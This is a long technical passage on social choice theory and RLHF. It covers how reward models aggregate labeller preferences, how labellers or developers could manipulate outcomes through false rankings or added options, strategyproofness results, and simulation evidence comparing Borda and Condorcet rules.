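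The developer still has influence under the weighted loss. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this loss ranks responses by a weighted win rate, which is the Borda score with $w$ in place of the sampling distribution. In the chatbot example, B therefore outscores A exactly when more than 20% of the space is closest to C. That share depends on the developer's choice of embedding, distance measure and boundaries for the space. An embedding that spreads blunt opinions widely and puts neutral answers close together would favour B. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but must decide when two responses count as close.

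That decision can go wrong without bad intent. An answer that supports a policy and one that opposes it may differ by a single word, and an embedding could place them close together. The guarantee wouldn't apply, because people would value the two answers very differently.

### Methods that count majorities

Developers can also keep asking about pairs but take a majority vote on each pair before training, which leads to Copeland's count of majority wins. A then wins in the chatbot example however often they draw C, as long as the training penalizes large scores only lightly. But this requires several labels for each pair. If only one person judges a pair, the majority's choice is that person's answer, and combining many such answers gives a Borda score again.

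Adding an exact copy of an option can also change the winner under Copeland's rule. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so each has one win. If the developer duplicates Y, X has two wins, each copy of Y has one and a half (their tie counts as half a win), and Z still has one. A developer who wants one option in such a cycle to win can therefore duplicate the option it beats.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, doesn't reduce preferences to a single score per response. It uses a model that predicts which of any two responses people would prefer, and trains the language model to produce responses that do well against those of any other language model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks a set of probabilities instead of one winner. Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of people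 who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z)\ge 0$$

In other words, people on average like a response drawn from $p$ at least as much as one drawn from $q$. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 100%, so A wins in the chatbot example no matter what share of the draws are C.

When three options form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier example with nine participants, A beat B by one vote, B beat D by five and D beat A by three, so the lottery gives A 56%, B 33% and D 11%. Without D, A would have had 100%. Adding an option like D can therefore still help B, but less than under minimax, where B would win outright.

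Exact clones change a maximal lottery only by dividing their group's probability among them. Halpern and colleagues note that near-clones can change it in other ways, no matter how similar they are. Suppose the developer adds a rewording of A that does just as well against B and C, and that 50.1% of people prefer to the original. The new version becomes the Condorcet winner and takes all of A's probability. A developer could use this to replace one version of the neutral answer with another that differs in a detail the developer cares about, though this wouldn't help B.

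Pásztor and colleagues describe the Nash solution as independent of the dataset, unlike the RLHF solution. This is true if the developer already knows what share of people prefer each option to each of the others. In practice, the developer has to estimate those shares from the comparisons it collects, and if nobody has compared A with B, the preference model's estimate for that pair is a guess. Pásztor and colleagues list the need for a representative preference model as a limitation.

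The paper's method trains a leader, which answers first, and a follower, which sees that answer and tries to improve on it. Without a penalty for drift, the leader gives the answer that does best against its strongest rival. This is the minimax rule, so the leader would share its weakness to clones. In a test with a small language model, the leader and a Nash-trained model did about equally well against each other, and each beat a model trained with standard RLHF in about 61% of comparisons. A preference model judged the results, and the test didn't vary which options or pairs were in the training data.

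### How much average usefulness is lost

These methods can be judged against average value to people as well as against a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly needs that information. Most comparisons therefore favour leaving the grants out, although mentioning them would do more good on average. The researchers prove that no deterministic method of scoring options from such comparisons can always rank the options by their average value to people, even with unlimited data.

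Gölz and colleagues calculate how bad the loss can be. They assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that users choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, where a higher $\beta$ means that they more reliably choose what they value more. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

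$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. Nash learning achieves this bound. For the Borda count, the guarantee is worse, but never worse than the square of this figure. If users choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. Nash learning then secures at least 43% of the best possible average value, and the Borda count at least 18%.

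These Borda figures assume no limit on how far the trained model can move from the starting model. With a limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most of the responses drawn for comparison are $c$, which the starting model almost never gives. The limit keeps $c$ rare in the trained model too, so the choice is effectively between $a$ and $b$. A tiny minority values $b$ at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at $1/\beta$ and $b$ at 0. Nearly all the comparisons that involve $a$ or $b$ are against $c$, and the minority's support can give $b$ a slightly better record than $a$. The trained model then almost always gives $b$, although $a$ is worth far more on average. Like the blunt answer in the chatbot example, $c$ decides a contest between two other responses. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses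 in each pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the sampling distribution and the distribution of the starting model's own responses. They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions match, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

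This is a good argument for the common practice of collecting comparisons on the model's own responses, but that practice doesn't make the sample neutral. B still outscores A if the starting model gives blunt answers more than 20% of the time, and the developer influences that frequency through earlier training. A guarantee about average value also can't settle whether A or B is the better outcome, because the five rankings don't show how much each participant cares.

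### When the reward model can't score responses freely

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can score each response independently. A real reward model has to score responses that weren't in its training data, so it relies on features that many responses share, and changing one score changes others. According to Halpern and colleagues, Luise Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model that adds up a fixed set of features with adjustable weights can rank one response above another even though every labeller prefers the second. This can happen under any loss function in a broad class that includes the standard one. Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy later extended the result to more flexible reward models.

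For example, suppose a reward model can score answers only by length, and everyone likes a long, detailed answer best, a short answer second, and the same short answer with a pointless extra word last. In two of the three comparisons, people prefer a much longer answer, and in the third they prefer a slightly shorter one. The best fit rewards length, so the short answer with the extra word scores higher than the one without it, although everyone prefers the latter. A real reward model has far more features and would probably get this case right, but the same conflict can arise between subtler features.

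The ranking here also depends on the sample. If the developer left out the long answer, the only remaining comparison would favour brevity, and the same reward model would rank the two short answers correctly. The choice of responses to sample can make a restricted reward model rank an option above one that everyone prefers to it, which no change to the options on the ballot could do under an ordinary Borda count.

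## Whether labellers gain by lying when a model is trained on their answers

The Borda count rewards burying, and the standard reward model ranks responses by Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore concluded that labellers may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

In the earlier burying example, two people ranked four options A, B, C, D and a third ranked them B, A, C, D. If they are labellers who each judge all six pairs, the third can give B the highest score with only two false answers out of the 18, by choosing C and D over A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds that people who understand the rule can also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide.

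Whether the liar benefits from a higher score for B depends on how the developer uses the scores, and researchers who made different assumptions about this have reached opposite conclusions.

### How one labeller can outweigh the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies $k$ labellers who each judge a fixed set of $n$ pairs of responses. Every response has known features, such as directness or caution, and a labeller's utility is a weighted sum of them. Labellers choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A labeller lies by adopting false weights and answering every question as if they were true. A training method is strategyproof if lying never raises the labeller's expected utility, whatever data the others provide.

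The developer wants the highest average utility across all labellers. Standard RLHF pools everyone's answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues test two existing methods that allow for differences between labellers. One maximises average utility, the other maximises the utility of the worst-off labeller, and neither is strategyproof.

For example, suppose a balanced response scores ½ on directness and ½ on caution, while a blunt one scores ¾ on directness and 0 on caution. One labeller cares only about directness and another only about caution, each with a weight of 1. The balanced response wins by a total of 1 to ¾. The first labeller then pretends to dislike caution as much as they like directness. The balanced response now seems worth nothing to them. Its total falls to ½, so the blunt response wins and the first labeller gets ¾ instead of ½.

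A lie can do far more damage if it concerns a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose all but one of the labellers want only accuracy, and their weights on it add up to 1. The remaining labeller wants only a favourite phrase. The first response scores 0.9999 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. The second scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on the phrase and 0.99995 on bullet points. If the remaining labeller claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, the second response wins by 0.99995 to 0.9999. The liar gains 0.01, and the other labellers together lose 0.9999.

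This example requires one person to claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, which a developer could prevent by limiting how much weight any labeller can have. But even without a rating scale, labellers can exaggerate a mild preference by consistently choosing the response they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who chooses a response 99% of the time seems to prefer it about eleven times as strongly as someone who chooses it 60% of the time.

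### What a strategyproof method gives up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. That is 20% with five labellers and 1% with a hundred, and more data doesn't help. The proof turns elections into training problems:

1. Each option becomes a response with a feature of its own. A labeller's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost nothing.
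2. A strategyproof training method now acts as a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if it doesn't use chance, it either always follows one labeller or can pick only from two responses.
3. Suppose it follows one labeller, whose second choice is everyone else's favourite and whose favourite everyone else ranks last. It picks a response with a total value of about 1, although another is worth almost $k$.
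4. Suppose it can pick only from two responses. If all the labellers share the same favourite and second choice, and neither is one of those two, the result is worth almost nothing.
5. If the method uses chance, Gibbard's 1977 theorem makes it a random mixture of these rules. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite but all share a second choice. Following any one labeller gives a total of about 1, when the shared second choice would give almost $k$. The rules limited to two responses could pick the shared choice, but if there are enough responses, at least one has almost no chance of being picked this way, and that one could be the shared choice.

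If no response has negative value to anyone, a developer who knows each labeller's favourite response can guarantee $1/k$ by picking a labeller at random and using their favourite. Each labeller then has at least a $1/k$ chance of getting the response they value most. Step 5 shows why the guarantee can't be higher.

### Taking the median on each feature

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

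1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's answers alone.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, find the medians that are possible within those margins.
4. Train the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The median limits what one person can achieve by exaggerating, as it does when people vote on a single scale. Because the developer can adjust each feature separately, only the sign of each feature's median matters. A labeller who likes a feature can't make its median positive by pretending to dislike it.

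With perfect information about everyone's reported weights, the method is exactly strategyproof. With limited data, someone who mildly likes a feature may seem to dislike it by chance, and can guard against this by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such exaggeration doesn't worsen their guarantee for the group. They also prove that, leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a labeller can gain by lying is about

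$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is larger when the labeller's questions give little information about some of them. Four times as many answers per labeller therefore halve the limit. The shortfall from the best average utility is at most about

$$\sqrt{d/k}+\kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $\kappa^*$ is a similar measure for the best model.

The second term is a serious practical problem. With 100 labellers and 15 features, $k\sqrt{d/n}$ falls below 1 only when each labeller answers more than 150,000 questions. The method may do better than this upper limit suggests, but the guarantee gives little information about ordinary labelling projects.

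The guarantee for the group also assumes that the median is close to the average when there are many labellers. This is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4. The average is 1, but the median is −1 however many labellers there are. The earlier example of Pell Grants fits this pattern, with a mildly opposed majority and a minority in great need.

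The assumption that features are independent may also fail. If more caution always means less directness, the developer can't adjust the two separately, and a labeller might have a reason to misreport one to influence the other.

### A separate vote on each query

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary pooled RLHF. They also assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features. But in their model, a deployed AI system answers queries by choosing between two given responses, with probabilities set by its scores.

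They define a family of rules called voting by issues, which settle each query separately. For query $z$, let $s_{z,i}$ be $+1$ if participant $i$ prefers the first response and $-1$ if they prefer the second. A function $f_z$ turns these votes into a number between $-1$ and $1$, and the system chooses the first response with probability

$$\frac{1+f_z(s_{z,1},\dots,s_{z,N})}{2}$$

The function's value must never fall when someone switches their vote to the first response, and a unanimous vote must decide the query. Majority voting meets both conditions, as does copying the vote of a randomly chosen participant.

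Every such rule is strategyproof, because a false vote can only make the system less likely to give the response the participant wants on that query and has no effect on other queries. Participants also can't exaggerate, because someone who mildly prefers a response casts the same vote as someone who strongly prefers it.

Pooled RLHF seems quite different, since it fits one set of weights to everyone's answers. But the best-fitting weights satisfy

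$$\sum_z q(z)\,(\mu_z-\hat p_z)\,\alpha_z=0$$

where $q(z)$ is how often query $z$ appears in training, $\mu_z$ is the share of labels that favour the first response, $\hat p_z$ is the trained model's probability of choosing it, and $\alpha_z$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The model may depart from the labels on a particular query, but these errors cancel out on every feature. They therefore cancel out in every participant's utility as well. Each person does as well on average as if the system had answered every query by copying a randomly drawn label.

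Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if queries appear equally often in training and in use, and labellers always choose the response they prefer. Under those conditions, it amounts to voting by issues.

### Why the results differ

In the burying example, the effect of the lie depends heavily on how the developer uses the scores. The table shows the percentage of the time that the trained model gives each response, before and after the third labeller lies. In the first two rows, the model chooses between two responses drawn at random, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume. In the other rows, it can give any of the four responses, and the developer adjusts a starting model that gives them equally often. Halpern and colleagues express that adjustment as multiplying each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score, and then rescaling so that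 the probabilities sum to 1. A higher $\beta$ favours high-scoring responses more strongly.

| Use of the scores | Labels | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from a random pair | Honest | 44% | 39% | 17% | 0% |
| Choose from a random pair | After the lie | 33% | 39% | 22% | 6% |
| Give any response, $\beta=1$ | Honest | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Give any response, $\beta=1$ | After the lie | 32% | 50% | 14% | 3% |
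| Give any response, $\beta=10$ | Honest | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Give any response, $\beta=10$ | After the lie | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

When the model chooses from random pairs, each response's share is its share of the 18 wins. The lie moves two wins from A, one to C and one to D, which the liar likes less, and B gains nothing, so the liar is worse off. When the model can give any response and $\beta$ is 1, the lie raises B's share but also makes C and D more common, so the liar gains only if they prefer B to A strongly enough. When $\beta$ is 10, the lie almost completely replaces A with B.

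Chatbots usually write their own answers instead of choosing between two supplied ones, so the lower rows are closer to how developers use RLHF. The strategyproofness result better fits a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, even in their setting, pooled RLHF is no longer strategyproof if labels are noisy, with labellers answering according to Bradley–Terry probabilities. Someone who honestly chooses a response 60% of the time can always gain by choosing it more often. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the result is the same as with noise-free labels, so the only loss is information about how strongly people feel.

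This kind of exaggeration may not be lying, because a labeller who always marks the response they prefer is following the usual instructions. Kleine Buening and colleagues partly avoid the issue by defining a lie as a false set of weights, so a labeller who corrects a chance error in an individual answer doesn't count as manipulating the result.

For honest but noisy labels, Wojtowicz and colleagues also give an upper bound on how far the result can be from the noise-free one. The difference is small if every labeller has a clear preference on every query, but the bound is loose if many are nearly indifferent on even one. In the kidney data that the researchers used, participants did waver, choosing differently 6.9% of the time when they saw the same comparison again.

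According to both papers, making a method strategyproof sacrifices some of the achievable benefit. Copying a randomly drawn participant's vote ignores how strongly people feel, so it can miss almost all of that benefit when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on four datasets, using preferences estimated from people's recorded choices. They measured benefit relative to choosing at random between the two responses.

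| Dataset | Average gap between majority and minority | Benefit lost by copying random participants |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment (chatbot responses) | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In the Community Alignment data, which came from 2,387 annotators, the strategyproof rule kept about three-quarters of the achievable benefit, far more than the worst-case theorems guarantee. Some annotators still did worse than they would have if the system had chosen at random, as some did under pooled RLHF and under the model with the highest average utility.

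These figures show what would be lost by requiring strategyproofness, not how often people lie, because the researchers treated the recorded answers as honest. They also depend on how accurately weighted sums of features describe people's preferences. Such models correctly predicted 74.5% of annotators' other choices in Community Alignment, but only 60.1% in Moral Machine, where guessing would get about half right. The Community Alignment annotators judged an average of 57 pairs each, far fewer than the pessimistic median's guarantee requires.

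### Paying for honest answers

Developers could also use payments to encourage honesty. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes a scheme that charges each labeller for any loss their answers cause the others, so that honesty is every labeller's best choice, whatever the others report. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also points to methods such as Bayesian truth serum, which use payments to elicit honest opinions that nobody can check directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Badly designed payments can also encourage lying, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) warns that workers may misreport to increase their pay as well as their influence. Other schemes, including those in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations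 with Golden Questions* (2025) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), reward careful work, which can discourage random clicking but does not stop a careful labeller from lying about a political preference.

### What the developer still chooses

The guarantees for the pessimistic median and voting by issues treat the queries and the labellers' influence as fixed, but the developer chooses them. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labellers are representative of the population. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever chooses the weights gains power, and note that in pooled RLHF the weights are already set by who joins the labelling pool.

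In the chatbot example, three of five participants prefer a neutral answer to a hedged one. The developer could send that comparison only to the two who prefer the hedged answer. With noise-free labels, the model would then give the hedged answer whenever it had to choose between those answers. Under voting by issues, the developer could instead ask all five participants but have the model give the hedged answer unless all five reject it. Both procedures meet the conditions for strategyproofness, so the developer could truthfully say that nobody had a reason to lie.

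## Simulations, computational limits and laboratory experiments

The theorems prove that under any acceptable rule somebody could sometimes gain by lying, and simulations estimate how often. A program generates many elections, counts the honest ballots, and checks whether any group of voters could get a winner they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else stays honest. In most of these studies, such a group exists two to three times as often under the Borda count as under minimax when there are three options. Under both rules, such groups exist more often when the ballot has more options.

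### How often some group could gain

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) compared eight voting rules using three sources of preferences. The first was a series of surveys from 1968 to 2008 in which Americans rated politicians from 0 to 100. The second was a spatial model, which places voters and candidates at random positions on one or more issues and assumes that voters prefer closer candidates. The third gave each voter a random ranking, with all rankings equally likely.

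| Source of preferences | Options | Borda manipulable | Minimax manipulable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey ratings | 3 | 55% | 28% |
| Survey ratings | 6 | 92% | 57% |
| Four issues, 99 voters | 3 | 45% | 20% |
| Four issues, 99 voters | 6 | 91% | 49% |
| One issue, 99 voters | 3 | 51% | 15% |
| One issue, 99 voters | 6 | 99.8% | 74% |
| Random rankings, 9 voters | 3 | 59% | 35% |
| Random rankings, 999 voters | 3 | 100% | 100% |

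Majority rule is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences only if false ballots are single-peaked too. These simulated voters can submit any ranking, so the figures for one issue do not contradict that result.

The last row shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. When many voters have random rankings, their preferences almost cancel out, so the winner's lead is tiny compared with the number of people who would like a different result. Real opinions are rarely so evenly balanced. Under this assumption, nearly every rule looks highly vulnerable to manipulation, although instant runoff was manipulable in only 17% of these elections.

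Much of the older research relies on random rankings. Nitzan (1985) used them in *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation* to study how often a single voter could gain by lying under the Borda count, plurality voting and a rule that lets voters distribute points as they like. Nitzan found that a change in one voter's preferences was more likely to affect the result under the Borda count than under plurality, but that the Borda count was more vulnerable to profitable lies only when there were few voters. The study did not include a Condorcet rule.

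In *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002) worked out which three-option elections a single voter or a group could manipulate. They treated every division of the voters among the six possible rankings as equally likely. This allows for lopsided electorates, which almost never occur when many voters are each given a random ranking. They concluded that the Borda count is significantly more vulnerable to manipulation than Copeland's rule.

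Teplova and Ianovski warn against reading too much into such figures, because a result for four voters and five candidates under one assumption may not hold elsewhere. Pritchard and Wilson (2009) found that, among rules that award points by position, the pattern of resistance to manipulation with five or more candidates is quite different from the pattern with three or four, which is a reason for caution about small ballots. But the comparison between Borda and minimax has the same result in all of Green-Armytage's models, except where both reach 100%.

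The Borda count is strategyproof for some restricted sets of rankings. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* proves that, if a set of rankings is varied enough, Borda is strategyproof on it under every tie-breaking rule only when the set consists of one ranking and its rotations. With three options, these rankings make up a cycle, which Dasgupta and Maskin had to exclude to make majority rule strategyproof. It is hard to think of a question about AI behaviour on which people would hold only those three views.

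### Which lies work

Green-Armytage also compared burying with compromising, which means raising the option the liars hope to elect, often above their real favourite. In the model with four issues and three options, burying alone worked in 29% of elections under Borda and 15% under minimax. Compromising alone worked in 12% under Borda and 0.3% under minimax.

Compromising almost never works under minimax. The liars already rank the rival above the Condorcet winner, so moving it further up their ballots gains it no votes against that winner. Under a Condorcet rule, liars can therefore do little except bury the winner.

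Voters don't need a complicated lie to change the result. Green-Armytage tested a simple one in which everyone who prefers some other candidate B to the winner ranks B first and the winner last. It worked in 92% to 99% of the elections where some lie could make the Borda count pick someone the liars preferred, depending on the source of preferences. The equivalent range for minimax was 92% to 98%.

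### Rules that resist burying

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 rules on 126,637 three-candidate elections built from 610 surveys in which Germans rated politicians between 1977 and 2008. The respondents had no obvious reason to misreport, since nothing depended on their answers. With three candidates, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always agree.

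| Rule | Manipulable | Honest voting picks the candidate with the highest total rating |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 38% | 95.4% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise Borda | 23% | 95.2% |
| Minimax | 15% | 95.2% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise instant runoff | 2% | 95.2% |

The second rule, which Duncan Black proposed, is less manipulable than the Borda count for a general reason. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one never creates an opportunity to lie, provided that under the original rule a majority acting together can elect anyone it likes. Leaving ties aside, the argument is short:

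1. Suppose W wins under the original rule and no lie works. W must be the Condorcet winner, because a majority that preferred another option could have elected it.
2. Suppose a group now lies under the combined rule to elect Q. Its members prefer Q to W and already rank them that way, so the lie gains Q no votes against W, and Q can't become the Condorcet winner.
3. Q can therefore win only if the lie leaves no Condorcet winner and the original rule then picks Q. But in that case the same lie would have worked under the original rule.

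The last rule in the table does best because instant runoff ignores a voter's lower choices until their higher ones are eliminated. In the earlier example with nine participants, all four B supporters buried A and made B win under minimax. Under the last rule, the same false ballots create a cycle, so the winner is decided by instant runoff. C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, its two supporters' votes go to A, and A beats B by 5 to 4.

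On this evidence, a developer who worries about burying should prefer this rule to minimax. When voters are honest, its results are almost as good. But the figures come from ratings of politicians, and ratings of chatbot answers could follow a different pattern.

All these percentages measure how often lying could succeed if the liars knew how everyone else would vote, as many as necessary joined in, and nobody retaliated. Green-Armytage and colleagues leave open how often people would manipulate and how much harm it would do. The simulations by Lehtinen in which strategic voting could leave voters better off included the Borda count. So a high percentage is a reason to distrust Borda ballots as a record of what people want, but it doesn't prove that manipulation would make the results worse.

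### Borda counts on real ballots

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted the ballots from 421 American instant-runoff elections held between 2004 and 2023. Many voters had ranked only some of the candidates, so a Borda count needed a rule for scoring the rest. They tried three such rules, along with two versions of the count that put more weight on the top places.

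They checked whether voters could elect a candidate they preferred by leaving others off the ballot (truncation) or by compromising, and whether removing losing candidates would change the winner.

| Version of the Borda count | Truncation works | Compromising works | Removing losers changes the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked candidates share the leftover points | 22.3% | 13.8% | 4.3% |
| Unranked candidates get nothing | 46.6% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
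| Shorter ballots give fewer points to every candidate | Never | 20.4% | 9.6% |
| Each place is worth twice the next one down | 12.1% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Gaps between places grow steadily towards the top | 17.8% | 16.6% | 5.1% |

The second version gives voters a strong incentive to manipulate, since they can deny points to every rival by naming only their favourite. The third removes that incentive by penalising short ballots, but it is the worst of the five on the other two measures. A developer who lets survey participants rank only their top few answers has to make the same choice.

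A 2022 race for the Alaska House of Representatives shows how both kinds of manipulation can work. The Republican, Sarah Vance, had 52% of the first-place votes against two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. If unranked candidates share the leftover points, Flora wins the Borda count by 92.5 points. Without Bryant, who was far behind, Vance wins, so Bryant acted as a filler option although nobody had planned it. Vance's supporters could also have changed the result with false ballots. Of the 735 who ranked Flora second and Bryant third, 186 could have made Vance win by naming only her. Ranking Flora below Bryant takes twice as many points from Flora per ballot, so 93 voters would have been enough.

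Fox and Bruyns did not test that stronger lie in all the elections, so their figures understate how often burying would work. They also think it would be difficult to coordinate so many voters, which is a fair assumption for a public election but less so for a small panel whose members can talk to one another.

They didn't test a Condorcet rule either, but 419 of the 421 elections had a Condorcet winner, and removing losing candidates can't change the result of a Condorcet rule in those elections. It can change the result in the other two, a school board race in Oakland and a city council race in Minneapolis, where the majorities formed a cycle. Those two races are about 0.5% of the elections, compared with 3% to 10% for the versions of Borda.

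### Whether a useful lie is hard to find

The existence of a useful false ballot might not matter if voters couldn't work out what it was. Computer scientists have explored this idea since 1989, when John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied how hard it is to compute such a ballot. Under the Borda count, a single voter can find one quickly with the method described earlier, which ranks rivals from weakest to strongest.

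Two liars have a harder task than one because they must coordinate. Suppose there are five options, and both liars put their favourite first. Each ballot then leaves 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four rivals. If every rival can take three more points and still lose, two identical ballots fail, because one rival gets six. The liars succeed if one ranks the rivals W, X, Y, Z and the other ranks them in reverse, because each rival then gets three points in total.

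This case is easy, but the rivals usually have different amounts of room, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten options, there are about 132 billion ways for two liars to rank the nine rivals. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation (2011)* proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two liars, so a quick method for every case would also provide quick methods for a huge family of other problems, which nobody has found.

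The same paper lists Condorcet rules that are hard to manipulate in this sense. Manipulating ranked pairs is NP-hard for a single liar, and manipulating minimax is NP-hard for two. In theory, ranked pairs therefore protects better against false ballots than the Borda count does.

But NP-hardness describes only the worst case, and elections that are difficult to manipulate may be rare. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation (2010)* tested two simple methods that assign the liars' points one score at a time. On more than 60,000 randomly generated elections, the better method found a manipulation with the fewest possible liars over 99% of the time. Keller and Hassidim (2017), in *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules*, take the number of liars as given and try to keep the strongest rival's score as low as possible. The relative gap between their method's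 result and the lowest achievable score shrinks towards zero as elections grow.

Agreement among voters can also make the liars' task easier. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda (2020)* reports Yongjie Yang's proof that two liars can solve the problem efficiently when the preferences are close enough to single-peaked.

Computational difficulty doesn't protect a vote with few options. A ballot with four options allows only 24 rankings, so a dishonest voter can try them all. Even when the ranking-based rule is hard to manipulate in theory, Green-Armytage's results suggest that putting one option first and another last usually works.

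### How often a random lie pays

There is also a theoretical reason why hardness can't offer much protection. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan asked what happens if a voter picks a false ranking at random. As *The Geometry of Manipulation (2009)* explains, they proved that with three options the lie pays with a probability that isn't negligible, if everyone's honest ranking is random and the rule treats all options alike. With $n$ voters, the probability is at least

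$$\frac{C\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the rule is from one that nobody can manipulate. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the rule's result would have to change for at least a tenth of all possible sets of ballots before it became unmanipulable.

This result has no bearing on computation with three options, since a liar can try all six rankings. *The Geometry of Manipulation* therefore extended it to four or more options, using a random lie that shuffles four neighbouring options on one voter's ballot. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives (2011)* concludes that a voter who can only test ballots and see which option would win can find a manipulation efficiently. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality (2011)* then removed the requirement that the rule treat all options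 alike.

These results show that no voting rule can make useful lies vanishingly rare in elections of this kind. But the guaranteed probability of gaining from a lie shrinks as the number of voters grows and is tiny with a thousand participants, so the results don't show that one labeller in a large project has much chance of gaining. The proofs also assume random rankings, which make most rules look worst.

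### Whether hardness would stop a developer

A developer can change the options instead of the votes. In Green-Armytage's spatial model with four issues, two candidates start on the ballot and others decide whether to join. The simulation counts how often a potential entrant could join, lose, and still change the winner to someone they prefer. With one potential entrant, this was possible in 1.5% of elections under the Borda count and 0.1% under minimax. With 35, the figures were 13.9% under Borda and 1.0% under minimax. A developer would have more opportunities, because it can add several options and doesn't depend on candidates whose own preferences give them a reason to enter.

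Finding the right options to add is often easy, because under the Borda count each added option changes the gap between A and B by a fixed amount. To make A lose, the developer can take each rival in turn and add whatever options help that rival against A. Making a particular option win is harder, because it must stay ahead of every rival at once, and an addition that helps B against A may hurt B against D.

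The table compares the Borda count with the strict Condorcet rule, under which no option wins if there is no Condorcet winner. A is the current winner and B is an option the developer wants to win instead.

| Goal | Borda count | Strict Condorcet rule |
|---|---|---|
| Make A lose by adding options | For each rival, add what helps it against A | Add one option that beats or ties A |
| Make A lose by deleting other options | For each rival, delete what helps A against it | Impossible |
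| Make B win by adding options | Search through combinations | Impossible |
| Make B win by deleting options | Search through combinations | Delete everything that beats or ties B |

Berker and colleagues cite a result by Elkind and colleagues that, for many common voting rules, it is computationally easy to work out how to change the winner by cloning (copying) options.

Even trying every combination of additions is practical at the scale of most surveys. A developer with 20 possible additions has 1,048,576 combinations to try, and an ordinary computer can recount the votes for all of them in minutes. With 40 there are about a trillion, which is still feasible for a company that trains large models. Trying every combination of 100 additions is infeasible, but the developer can stop at the first ballot that works.

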